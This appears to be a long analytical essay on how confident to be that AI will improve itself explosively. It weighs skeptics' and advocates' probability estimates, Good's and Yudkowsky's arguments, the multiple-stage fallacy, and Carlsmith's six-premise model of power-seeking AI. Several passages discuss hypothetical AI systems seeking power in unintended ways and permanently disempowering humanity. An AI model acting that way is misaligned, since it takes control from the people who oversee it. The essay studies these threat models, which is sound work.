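# How confident to be that AI will improve itself explosively: the arguments of skeptics and advocates

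## What is claimed about self-improving AI, and who believes it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more in the next round. Explosive self-improvement is a much stronger idea, in which the loop speeds up by itself and takes AI far beyond human ability in a short time. Writers also call this an intelligence explosion, a hard takeoff or "foom". Its advocates are people who think it likely, including those who dread it. Skeptics think it unlikely, or think nobody has grounds for high confidence in it.

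Both skeptics and advocates include people who have thought about the question for years, and their stated probabilities range from under 1% to 60% or more. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but a good part of it arises because people use the same name for different claims.

### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter.

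Later authors quote a passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many of them date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

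The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because an explosion may not follow even if every machine in the series can design a better one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, that successor manages a gain of only 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its maker, but none exceeds about 2.4 times the ability of the first. Now suppose instead that every successor is 50% more capable than its maker and takes half as long to build as the one before. If the first successor takes a year to build, capability grows past any limit within two years. Both cases satisfy Good's premises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find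 or if some scarce input limits the process.

### A faster and more local claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, took up Good's argument and said how fast the explosion would go and where it would happen, which Good had not done. In late 2008, in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that AI development was likely at some point to produce a fast, local increase in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant within one AI project, without a similar increase elsewhere. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly make advances that would take people decades, probably including machinery built molecule by molecule.

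Yudkowsky did not insist that an AI's rise would take only weeks, and wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that his argument would still hold if it took two years. A day earlier, Hanson's *What Core Argument?* had summarized the claim as a single AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week, which Hanson guessed to be more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He had in mind some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth, then more. The two had been arguing since June, and by December they still had not agreed on how to state the question.

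Whether the rise takes a week or two years matters. Hanson pointed out that if it takes two years and people can see it after one, the world has a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project could perhaps keep its secret that long. This dispute about secrecy is separate from the one about whether the rise could take only a week.

### Five claims under one name

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, most of them economists, largely avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it so inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers nearly everything since the dawn of humanity. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead define four narrower ideas, which are the first four rows below. The fifth comes from the exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

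| Claim | What has to happen | What may still fail to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps AI research | The output of today's systems goes into building tomorrow's | Any lasting change in the pace |
| AI can do AI research alone | AI makes technical advances at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Firms replacing their researchers; progress that keeps accelerating |
| Progress accelerates by itself | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs | The acceleration lasting long enough to take AI far past people |
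| Capability grows without limit | The growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date | One system getting ahead of the others |
| One system leaves all others behind in weeks | A single AI, small at first, outgrows the rest of the world together | Literally infinite growth |

One development in the table does not necessarily lead to the next. For example, a company could fully automate its research with AI and still see progress slow, because the easy discoveries had been made or because experiments needed more computing power than it had. Progress could also accelerate by itself while a fixed number of human researchers kept working, since the definition requires only that their number not grow. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at AI research but much more slowly at the rest of the economy's work. Their rough calculation puts the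 current feedback loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

Growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at a finite date. If capability $C$ grows in proportion to itself, so that $dC/dt = kC$, the growth is exponential, with a constant percentage gain per year and a finite $C$ on every date. If it grows in proportion to its own square, so that $dC/dt = kC^2$, the growth is hyperbolic. Starting from $C_0$, the solution is $C = C_0/(1 - kC_0t)$, which goes to infinity at $t = 1/(kC_0)$. Progress that accelerates by itself today follows a hyperbolic curve only while the feedback loop keeps its strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop may well weaken along the way, and they count even a temporary spurt as notable.

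*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a skeptical paper by a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, shows how much depends on the shape of the growth curve. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, but twenty if it doubled every two years. In a hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, grown a thousandfold after 17.9 and reached infinity at 18. Thorstad warns against extrapolating such growth, citing world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. In a well-known 1960 model, population reached infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

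Advocates do not need growth to become infinite. Thorstad reports that most of them have in mind a machine some orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The philosopher David Chalmers describes one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Advocates could still be right if hyperbolic growth broke down after producing such a machine. The population example therefore refutes the claim about infinity but leaves explosive self-improvement possible. It does show that a few decades of fast growth are poor evidence that growth will continue for further orders of magnitude.

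Whether the growth would be local is another separate question. A later post on Hanson's blog, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, defines "foom" as one initially small system quickly becoming vastly more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Someone can reject foom in this sense and still take very fast growth seriously, in AI or across the economy. Hanson, who counts as the leading skeptic, held a view in 2008 that is itself wild by ordinary standards. He thought historical trends gave reason to watch, some time in the next century, for a transition lasting several years to world economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He could also imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others.

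### Stating a degree of belief

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is somewhat more likely than not might have a credence of 60% in it. A credence should have some basis. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a man who told a reporter that his chance of winning the lottery was "fifty-fifty", since he would either win or not. He counted two outcomes but ignored that millions of combinations lose and only one wins. People make the same mistake about AI when they give explosive self-improvement roughly even odds because it will either happen or not.

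Bets are one way to learn someone's credence. Under the same post, a reader calling himself Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI with no attention to making it friendly to people, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take ten dollars now and pay a thousand, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. The money arrived and the bet is on. Leaving interest aside, these terms break even at a probability of 1%, so Yudkowsky was in effect putting the probability below that. When another reader asked how long the world had to survive, Unknown suggested that a week would be enough, so the bet is partly about speed. But Yudkowsky would also keep the ten dollars if nobody ever built such an AI, so a person with a low credence in an explosion could take his side simply by doubting that anyone would build the AI.

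Forecasters are well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often their claims prove true. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster announced a 70% chance. Judging calibration requires a record of many comparable claims, which is a problem here because an intelligence explosion happens at most once. Good gave a probability of more than 50% to an ultraintelligent machine by the year 2000. He was wrong, but this doesn't show that he was poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated person is wrong about nearly half of the claims to which he gives 51%.

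Advocates tend to present the argument for explosive self-improvement as disjunctive, meaning that only one of several routes has to work, while skeptics tend to present it as conjunctive, meaning that every one of several conditions has to hold. With the same modest probabilities for the parts, the two presentations give very different totals. In a conjunctive case, a traveller arrives on time only if all three of her flights run on time. If each flight independently has an 80% chance of doing so, her chance is 51%. In a disjunctive case, someone locked out of the house gets in if a neighbour has a spare key, a back window is open, or a flatmate is on the way home. If each of these independently has a 40% chance, his chance is 78%. His chance is lower if the routes share a weakness. For example, when the household is on holiday, the windows are shut and nobody is on the way home.

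A person can give 95% to the weakest claim in the table and 1% to the strongest without contradiction. If one system leaves all others behind through self-improvement, then AI helps AI research, so the strongest claim cannot be more probable than the weakest, but it can be far less probable. To take invented numbers, suppose someone gives 95% to AI helping substantially with AI research. If that happens, she gives 50% to progress accelerating by itself at some point. If it does accelerate, she gives 20% to AI getting far beyond people in a short time, and if all of this happens, 10% to one system leaving all others behind. The product is just under 1%. An advocate who starts from the same 95% and gives 90% to each later step ends up at 69%. The two could agree entirely about how useful AI is to AI researchers today. News that it had become more useful would change either person's final estimate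 only to the extent that it affected their estimates of the three later steps.

### From possible to inevitable

In practice people often skip those steps. A reader named Phil objected to this under Yudkowsky's post in December 2008. He complained that when he and others said outcomes other than foom were possible, Yudkowsky kept answering that foom was possible, as if that contradicted them. It seemed to him that Yudkowsky was arguing for "FOOM is possible" and then treating this as proof that "FOOM is inevitable". Phil also complained that when he said the climb to the first genius-level AI might take place on a human timescale, Yudkowsky kept replying that the climb must eventually become much faster, which is compatible with Phil's claim.

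The post gives Phil some grounds. Yudkowsky recommends asking of each scenario whether the world allows it or prohibits it, which is a sensible way to avoid fixing on a single story. But an allowed scenario may have any probability above zero. He also argues that an AI which fooms at all is likely to do so in fewer than $10^{15}$ sequential operations or in more than $10^{19}$, because the range in between is a small part of the scale of all conceivable durations. On a two-gigahertz processor, those figures come to a little under a week and a little over 150 years. He admits that this version of the reasoning is naive, and even a better version would concern only how fast an explosion would go if one happened. A reader impressed by "less than a week" may easily feel that the explosion itself has become more likely, though the argument gives no reason to think so.

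Yudkowsky wrote "likely", whereas Good wrote "unquestionably". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later and longer paper by Yudkowsky, treats the returns from using intelligence to make more intelligence as an open problem.

Skeptics can also slip from "nobody has shown this" to "this is false". Thorstad argues carefully that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim, that its defenders owe extraordinary evidence, and that a low credence is appropriate until they provide it. That seems a fair account of who bears the burden of proof. But he also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, which is a much stronger claim than that its defenders haven't met that burden. His argument does little to establish whether a low credence should be 10% or one in a million.

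### Who holds which credence

Thorstad lists Chalmers and Bostrom among the philosophers who advocate the claim, and Good, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among the major AI researchers who do. He says that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers agree in surveys. Few of these people have published a probability for the strong claim. Bostrom comes fairly close, since by Thorstad's account he thinks it highly likely that the takeoff will be either "fast" (minutes, hours or days) or "moderate" (months or years). Someone who expects a three-year takeoff can agree with Bostrom and still reject everything Yudkowsky wrote about a takeoff in weeks.

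The best-known low figure is Hanson's estimate of "under 1%" for the chance that a single AI suddenly fooms into an unfriendly thing that takes over the world and, for instance, kills or enslaves everyone. This explanation of the figure comes from a reply to Phil, who had remarked that he did not recall Hanson ever granting foom more than 5%. The reply is almost certainly Hanson's own, since others later credited him with the same number and scope, and it describes even a 1% risk of this as serious. The figure excludes a friendly explosion, an explosion spread over many firms, and every slower way in which AI might go badly. According to one participant in a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, Hanson's estimate of existential risk from AI of all kinds, mostly from brain emulations, was somewhere between 1% and 50%.

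Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of Yudkowsky's on the same forum, also put the probability at about 1% that somebody would stumble on a simple algorithm that can improve itself until it is superhuman and takes over the universe. He gave a number only "if forced", because he distrusted numerical probabilities for informal arguments, and he too said that it was not his estimate of the risk from AI in general. Both estimates apply to the last row of the table, with extra conditions added.

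The high figure that now circulates most is for a different claim, that AI research will be automated. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at 60% or more that AI research and development with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a figure of 30% by 2027. Clark calls his view reluctant and says he feels dwarfed by its implications. His forecast could come true even if the successor were not much better than its parent and the next one came no sooner.

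One could therefore accept both Clark's 60% probability of automated AI research by 2028 and Hanson's probability of at most 1% that a single exploding system ever carries out a hostile takeover. The takeover could then follow that automation in at most one case out of sixty. Someone might believe this because they expect returns to research to diminish quickly or rival laboratories to stay close together. They would need to believe it with some confidence, and Clark's benchmark trends could not justify that confidence.

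## Writing out everything the claim requires

Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research but puts the chance of an explosion at 1% must think that some further condition will probably fail. To find out which one, skeptics list everything that explosive self-improvement would require, assign a probability to each item and multiply. A long list tends to produce a small number. Advocates suspect, sometimes correctly, that the answer comes from the length of the list.

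### Mary at the supermarket

Alexander Kruel, who gave his 1% only "if forced", made a similar argument in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011). He was responding to people around the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, who often called their case disjunctive.

Kruel's example is the prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. It sounds likely if hunger, thirst or the need for a new coffee machine would each be enough to send her there. It sounds less likely if she must have money, need something and find the supermarket open. The first version assumes she has money and the supermarket is open, and Kruel adds that he doesn't know whether Mary is a human or a dog.

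He thought advocates argued about AI in the first way. They listed many ways a machine could become dangerous, but all of them required artificial general intelligence (AI with a person's whole range of intellectual ability) and its explosive self-improvement. A prediction can't be more probable than what it requires. If the probability of an explosion is 5%, the probability of a disaster that requires one is at most 5%, however many forms the disaster could take.

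Kruel then argued that explosive self-improvement seems like a simple idea only because ordinary language leaves it vague. Defining each word, he said, would produce many more statements that must all be true, so the requirements would be "strongly conjunctive".

This second step is weaker than the first. Defining a claim reveals conditions it already contained, and we can learn little about their probability from their number alone. Mary's shopping trip also requires that shops still exist tomorrow and that money still works. If twenty such conditions are independent and each has a probability of 99.9%, the probability that they all hold is about 98%. Kruel's post doesn't list the conditions for an explosion or estimate their probabilities.

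One reader made this complaint at the time, saying Kruel had suggested that the scenario might require several conditions to all hold but hadn't argued that it was improbable. In ten minutes, the reader came up with four conditions himself and gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98%. Another reader told Kruel that if he saw only a 5% chance of a smarter-than-human AI improving itself recursively, he should say so instead of blaming a general problem with reasoning under uncertainty. This seems to me like good advice for any skeptic, because people can argue about a specific probability.

 

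The most fundamental reply is that anyone can write any claim in either framing, so the choice between them is a false one. For example, Mary goes shopping if the shop is open, she has money, and she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. Equally, she goes if the shop is open and she has money and is hungry, or if the shop is open and she has money and is thirsty, and so on. Both versions make the same claim, with the same probability. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, himself a doubter, granted much the same point in a 2011 interview that Kruel quotes. He said that people can rephrase any prediction as a product of indefinitely many conditions.

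So the labels "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" don't settle the disagreement. A third reader restated Kruel's point in a way that answers the objection, saying that separate routes help less than they seem to if each route itself depends on a chain of conditions. In Mary's case, every route requires the shop to be open and Mary to have the money, so those are the conditions to worry about.

Kruel's post also shows how skeptics can list too many requirements. He combined beliefs held by people around the Institute into one sentence, and noted that it required, among other things, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a particular theory of decision-making and an intelligence explosion. Readers objected that an explosion doesn't require any of the others. Multiplying the probabilities of all an advocate's beliefs gives the probability that the advocate is right about everything,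 which is tiny for anyone.

### Six assumptions and 84%

Kruel repeated his complaint on LessWrong, in a discussion under an interview with the computer scientist Michael Littman. This time he objected to confidence in Yudkowsky's explosion within weeks or hours. He compared that confidence to expecting a Babylonian mathematician to discover modern science because somebody had uploaded him into a supercomputer. Another reader defended the advocate's side by listing six assumptions and giving a probability for each.

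| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| Over the last hundred years, people have created technology to achieve certain goals | about 1 |
| Some technology does its job far better than its closest biological counterpart | about 1 |
| Evolution would have needed millennia to produce anything equivalent | at least 0.99 |
| Human intelligence is the main cause of such technology | about 0.9 |
| Machines could in principle do what human intelligence does in developing technology | at least 0.99 |
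| Such machines would be significantly better at it than people | at least 0.95 |

The product is $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.84$, and the reader claimed a little over 0.8. But he concluded only that people could *in principle* develop systems significantly better than themselves at developing technology. He stopped there to see whether Kruel disagreed with him so far.

Kruel doubted that a rocket's advantage over a bird carries over to intelligence, and he questioned whether any level of general intelligence exists above the human one. The reader concluded that he and Kruel disagreed about the last two assumptions, and called this progress. When he asked what confidence would be justified instead, they got no further because Kruel distrusted numerical estimates of confidence.

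A different participant was uneasy about the fourth assumption. He wrote that if everybody could think twice as fast, technology would not advance twice as fast, because building and testing things is the slow part. He accepted that the assumption might be true in some sense but worried that people would use it in another. Technology could require intelligence even if something else limits how fast it advances, and an explosion depends on how fast it advances.

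The 84% is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because the premises imply the conclusion but it might also be true for some other reason. For example, better machines could be possible even if tinkering mattered more than intelligence in human history. If a conclusion *requires* a set of conditions, the probability that they all hold is instead an upper bound. The product equals the probability of the conclusion only if the list includes every necessary condition and no unnecessary ones.

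Even if explosive self-improvement is possible in principle, at least four more conditions must hold for it to happen this century. The numbers in the table below are invented, and each assumes that everything above it holds.

| Condition | Skeptic | Undecided | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better than people at developing technology are possible | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Such machines come into existence this century | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
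| They do much of the work of AI research | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| AI progress accelerates by itself | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| The acceleration takes AI far past people in a short time | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.9% | 11% | 52% |

All three people accept the reader's six assumptions. Raising the 0.84 to 1 would increase the undecided person's estimate only from 11% to 13%. The last two conditions account for most of the gap between the skeptic and the advocate, a factor of 34 out of 55. The six assumptions do not affect either condition.

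### Conditions that stand or fall together

The phrase "assumes that everything above it holds" matters a great deal. The rule for two conditions is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A),$$

and a longer list works the same way, with each new condition judged on the supposition that all the earlier ones have come true. Multiplying $P(A)$ by plain $P(B)$ is correct only if the truth of $A$ makes no difference to $B$.

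Suppose there are even odds that AI research is the kind of work that yields readily to more and better AI labour. If it is, each of four links in the chain holds with a probability of 90%. If it isn't, each holds with a probability of 10%. Taken alone, every link then has a probability of 50%, and someone who treats the four as independent gets $0.5^4$, or about 6%. The right answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.33.$$

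The mistake makes the estimate less than a fifth of what it should be. The first link still has a probability of 50%, but if it holds, AI research is probably the yielding kind, and the probability of the second link rises to 82%. The third rises to 89% and the fourth to 90%. Nearly all the doubt is about the first link, and the careless calculation counts that doubt four times.

Assuming that the conditions are independent can also make the product of their probabilities too large. If laboratories reach human-level AI only by using most of the computing power the world can supply, they will have less room to expand afterwards, so a condition about further growth becomes less probable. In an argument for an explosion, though, a single fact, such as that more labour speeds up AI research, probably makes several conditions more likely at once, so a skeptic who ignores dependence will usually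 arrive at too low a probability.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistaken estimate the "multiple-stage fallacy", and his main example comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces his explanation that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of the contest's six remaining stages, and $0.5^6$ is 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

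Trump's win alone does not show that 2% was wrong. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) gives a better objection. Every candidate had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, build an organization and collect delegates, so the same reasoning would have given each of the seventeen original candidates about 2%. Their chances would have added up to 27%, leaving a 73% chance that nobody on the list would win. The paper also notes that winning one stage helps a candidate win the next, and that losing a stage need not end a campaign.

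Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* adds that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. With the same 50% chance of passing each stage, Trump's overall chance would have been 6% with four stages and 0.8% with seven. By the last stage, when party leaders might have tried to stop him, he had won so much that their chance of succeeding was far below 50%.

Silver's own account of the error was different. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he said he had translated "subjective odds" into percentages without a statistical model, partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that giving Trump a 10% or 15% chance would have been entirely appropriate. Six stages at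 70% each give about 12%. Moving each stage from 50% to 70%, a seemingly modest change, multiplies the combined probability by more than seven.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, argues that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give too low an answer. People use unconditional probabilities when each should assume that the earlier stages have happened, and even those who know better find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by a late stage. Silver, for example, probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already been winning for months. People also overlook other ways to reach a stage. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list will drive any estimate towards zero (even ten stages at 80% each come to 11%), and a skeptic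 with a motive will be tempted to lengthen the list.

Yudkowsky had called one of Jeff Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work for Kaufman. Kaufman answers that his probabilities *were* conditional, as a footnote explained. For instance, he thought a simulation of him was unlikely to be too expensive to run, since a society able to run one at all would probably have very cheap computers. He looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none worth counting. He admits that an early version had too many categories of "other" failures, which together came to 75%, and says he corrected this. He also says he was not a motivated skeptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

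Kaufman seems to have the stronger argument about the method itself. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are correct, so is their product, however many stages there are. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers. If so, the fault must lie in the numbers people use or the routes they leave out. A critic can weaken an estimate by identifying a number that is too low or a stage that an AI could skip. Otherwise, the critic has only a reason to check the estimate, because the same objection would apply equally to a low estimate that was right.

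Kaufman's positive evidence is weaker. He observes that people who run websites routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by breaking the path into steps, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But these people can count how many visitors completed each step last month. Nobody has similar counts of AI projects that went from automated research to self-sustaining acceleration. Breaking the question into steps doesn't supply that data, though it still shows where people disagree.

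Writing out the conditions makes advocates state what they are committed to. With five conditions, an overall credence of 60% requires an average of about 90% for each condition, given that the earlier ones hold. A credence of 1% requires about 40%. Either set of numbers could be right, but an advocate who only replies "multiple-stage fallacy" has not defended the 90% estimates.

### Carlsmith's six premises

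The most thorough decomposition of this kind concerns a neighbouring question, the chance that AI systems take power from humanity for good. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the period up to 2070. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American funder, and he gave a probability to each of six premises on the supposition that the earlier ones held:

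1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
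4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith arrived at about 5%, which he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. With six premises, a total of 5% implies an average of 61% per premise, and 10% implies 68%. A small increase in each premise, about seven percentage points on average, therefore doubles the total.

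None of Carlsmith's six premises includes an explosion, and he writes that he focuses less than some others on recursive self-improvement and very rapid gains in capability. His figure therefore doesn't estimate how likely explosive self-improvement is. Someone could accept all six premises and still expect AI to improve at a steady pace.

Carlsmith also offered a version with three premises: such systems become feasible, safe ones prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His combined probability was 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Soares thought 77% was probably still too low, partly because he might not have allowed fully for the multiple-stage fallacy.

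Carlsmith and Soares reached different estimates because they disagree about AI. The form of the argument does not force a low answer, since Soares used it and reached 77%. The length of Carlsmith's list alone does not explain his low estimate either, since it stayed at about 5% when six premises became three, though he may have chosen the shorter list's numbers to agree with the longer one's.

Soares was right that a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith himself suggested that people might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. As he says, his 5% covers only cases in which all six premises are true, so the total risk must be at least somewhat higher. In a discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he accepted that his method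 raised questions about multiple-stage fallacies, but replied that failing to split a claim into premises can hide how many things it requires.

### Chains made of imprecise concepts

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, raises a different doubt, which applies even when every number has been conditioned correctly. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he distrusts long chains of reasoning whose concepts are vague. He thinks that over ten or thirty years "the concepts shift like sand under your feet". Much early thinking about AI risk was about designs quite unlike today's systems, which learn from data, and he is unsure which of the old worries still apply. He lists self-improvement among those that may not.

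He illustrates the problem with the tax on land values favoured by followers of the economist Henry George. The argument that this tax distorts no one's decisions, because nobody can make more land, looks sound and has persuaded many people. But somebody has to measure the value of the land apart from what its owner has built there, and that step can reintroduce inefficiency.

A phrase can also change meaning between links in a chain about self-improvement. In one link, "AI does AI research" may mean that AI writes the code and runs the experiments. In the next, it may mean that AI also chooses which experiments are worth running. Each link seems plausible under its own meaning, but the chain needs a single meaning that makes all of them plausible.

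Sempere is also uneasy about how quickly people around him dismissed Carlsmith's method. He felt social pressure to accept Soares's charge of bias, as if someone had debunked conjunctive reasoning for good. He argues that when a careful decomposition gives a low number, the method may be biased or the outcome may really require many things, and he would put some probability on each explanation. He gives about a 10% chance to a catastrophe and thinks estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably incorrect.

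He suggests, among other things, separately estimating the chance that a model's concepts are sound enough to support the argument and the chance of the outcome if they aren't. Suppose a chain gives an explosion a 50% chance, a forecaster has 60% confidence in its concepts, and she would otherwise say 10%. Her estimate should be $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1$, or 34%. If the chain gives 1% and her other numbers stay the same, her estimate should be 4.6%. Distrust of the concepts lowers the advocate's number but more than quadruples the skeptic's. Kruel wanted people to include doubts about their methods in their estimates, but he does not seem to have noticed that this also counts against a very low estimate built on a long list of vague conditions.

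### Signs of a bad chain

Some faults in a chain show up before anyone argues about the individual probabilities.

- The conclusion could still come true with one of the conditions false. Then that condition does not belong in the product, or the product covers only some of the ways the thing could happen.
- Merging two neighbouring conditions changes the total. The undecided person in the table above gave 0.5 and then 0.4, so she should give 20% to the two together. If she says 35% when someone puts the combined question to her directly, at least one of her numbers is wrong.
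- The same treatment makes the alternatives improbable too. If a skeptic's list gives an explosion 2%, and an equally long list gives 2% to AI progress staying steady or slowing down, the lists have produced the small numbers.
- Every probability lies between 40% and 80%, or the same one keeps recurring. Some conditions for an explosion are surely close to certain, and others may be very doubtful.
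- A late condition has the probability that its author would give it today, although the author would be astonished to see the earlier ones come true.
- The last link is milder than the claim. A chain that ends at "machines could in principle be better inventors than people" may be excellent as far as it goes, but it gives no probability for an explosion.

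## Adding up separate routes to the same outcome

An outcome is less likely when it depends on a long chain of conditions, but advocates usually argue that there are several alternative routes to an explosion, which makes it more likely. Someone can think each route rather unlikely and still be fairly confident that at least one will work.

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky described how he builds a case from separate routes to the same outcome. He recommends considering every scenario that the world allows, but describing them all makes a writer less persuasive, because the text gets longer, the theory looks more complicated and the writer sounds unsure.

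Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers avoid this kind of argument in their closing speeches. A prosecutor could offer good evidence that the defendant killed a colleague to hide embezzlement, or out of jealousy, or because the colleague had blocked his promotion. Prosecutors rarely do this, even though the defendant is more likely to have had at least one of these motives than any particular one.

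### Three slogans

Yudkowsky next looks for arguments that would each be enough alone. He works an argument out in detail and then sees whether he can compress it until it fits on a T-shirt. If he can, the argument probably doesn't need all its details to be right at once. He offers three arguments for a hard takeoff that pass this test:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months while people do the research, so what happens once computers do it?
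- Human brains are very similar in design to chimpanzee brains, yet people are far more powerful, so small improvements in design must bring large gains around the human level.
- A human brain has only four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much hardware.

He calls these "to some extent disjunctive", since he can imagine one of them causing a hard takeoff even if the other two are false. He also says none of the slogans would convince him without the detailed work behind it.

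The T-shirt test is good for catching arguments that depend on a lot of detail, but much worse for catching a missing assumption, because slogans leave things out. For example, "The wheel drives the pump, and the pump lifts the water that turns the wheel" would fit on a T-shirt. Many people have tried to build that machine, but it always runs down because it loses energy to friction.

Yudkowsky's hardware argument doesn't seem to be enough on its own. A reader of the post pointed out that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours and twice as large as those of other dolphins, yet aren't massively more powerful than those other dolphins. Elephants have even heavier brains. Extra hardware helps a mind whose design can use it, and the chimpanzee argument is about how much a better design helps. A thousandfold gain in hardware would also be a single jump, and the larger AI would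 have to find further improvements for the growth to continue.

The chimpanzee argument may show that a slightly better design makes a much better mind, but it leaves open how hard the better design is to find. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on this in the comments to one of the last posts in the debate. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws, such as chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas, and that correcting them would speed up the cognitive part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson seems right that noticing a flaw is a long way from fixing it, but the flaws do suggest that minds could be much better than human ones, which the argument also requires.

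That leaves recursion, where computers take over the research that makes computers better. If they work twice as fast after each doubling, but each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, progress stays at one doubling every eighteen months. It accelerates only if the amount of research needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the computers' speed.

All three arguments therefore depend on roughly the same assumption, that the next improvement will be easy enough to find with the ability gained from the last one. If that assumption is false, all three fail together. Hanson made a similar point about the whole theory when he wrote that a real foom needs a loop much stronger than the "contrary muting effects".

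### What a shared requirement does to the total

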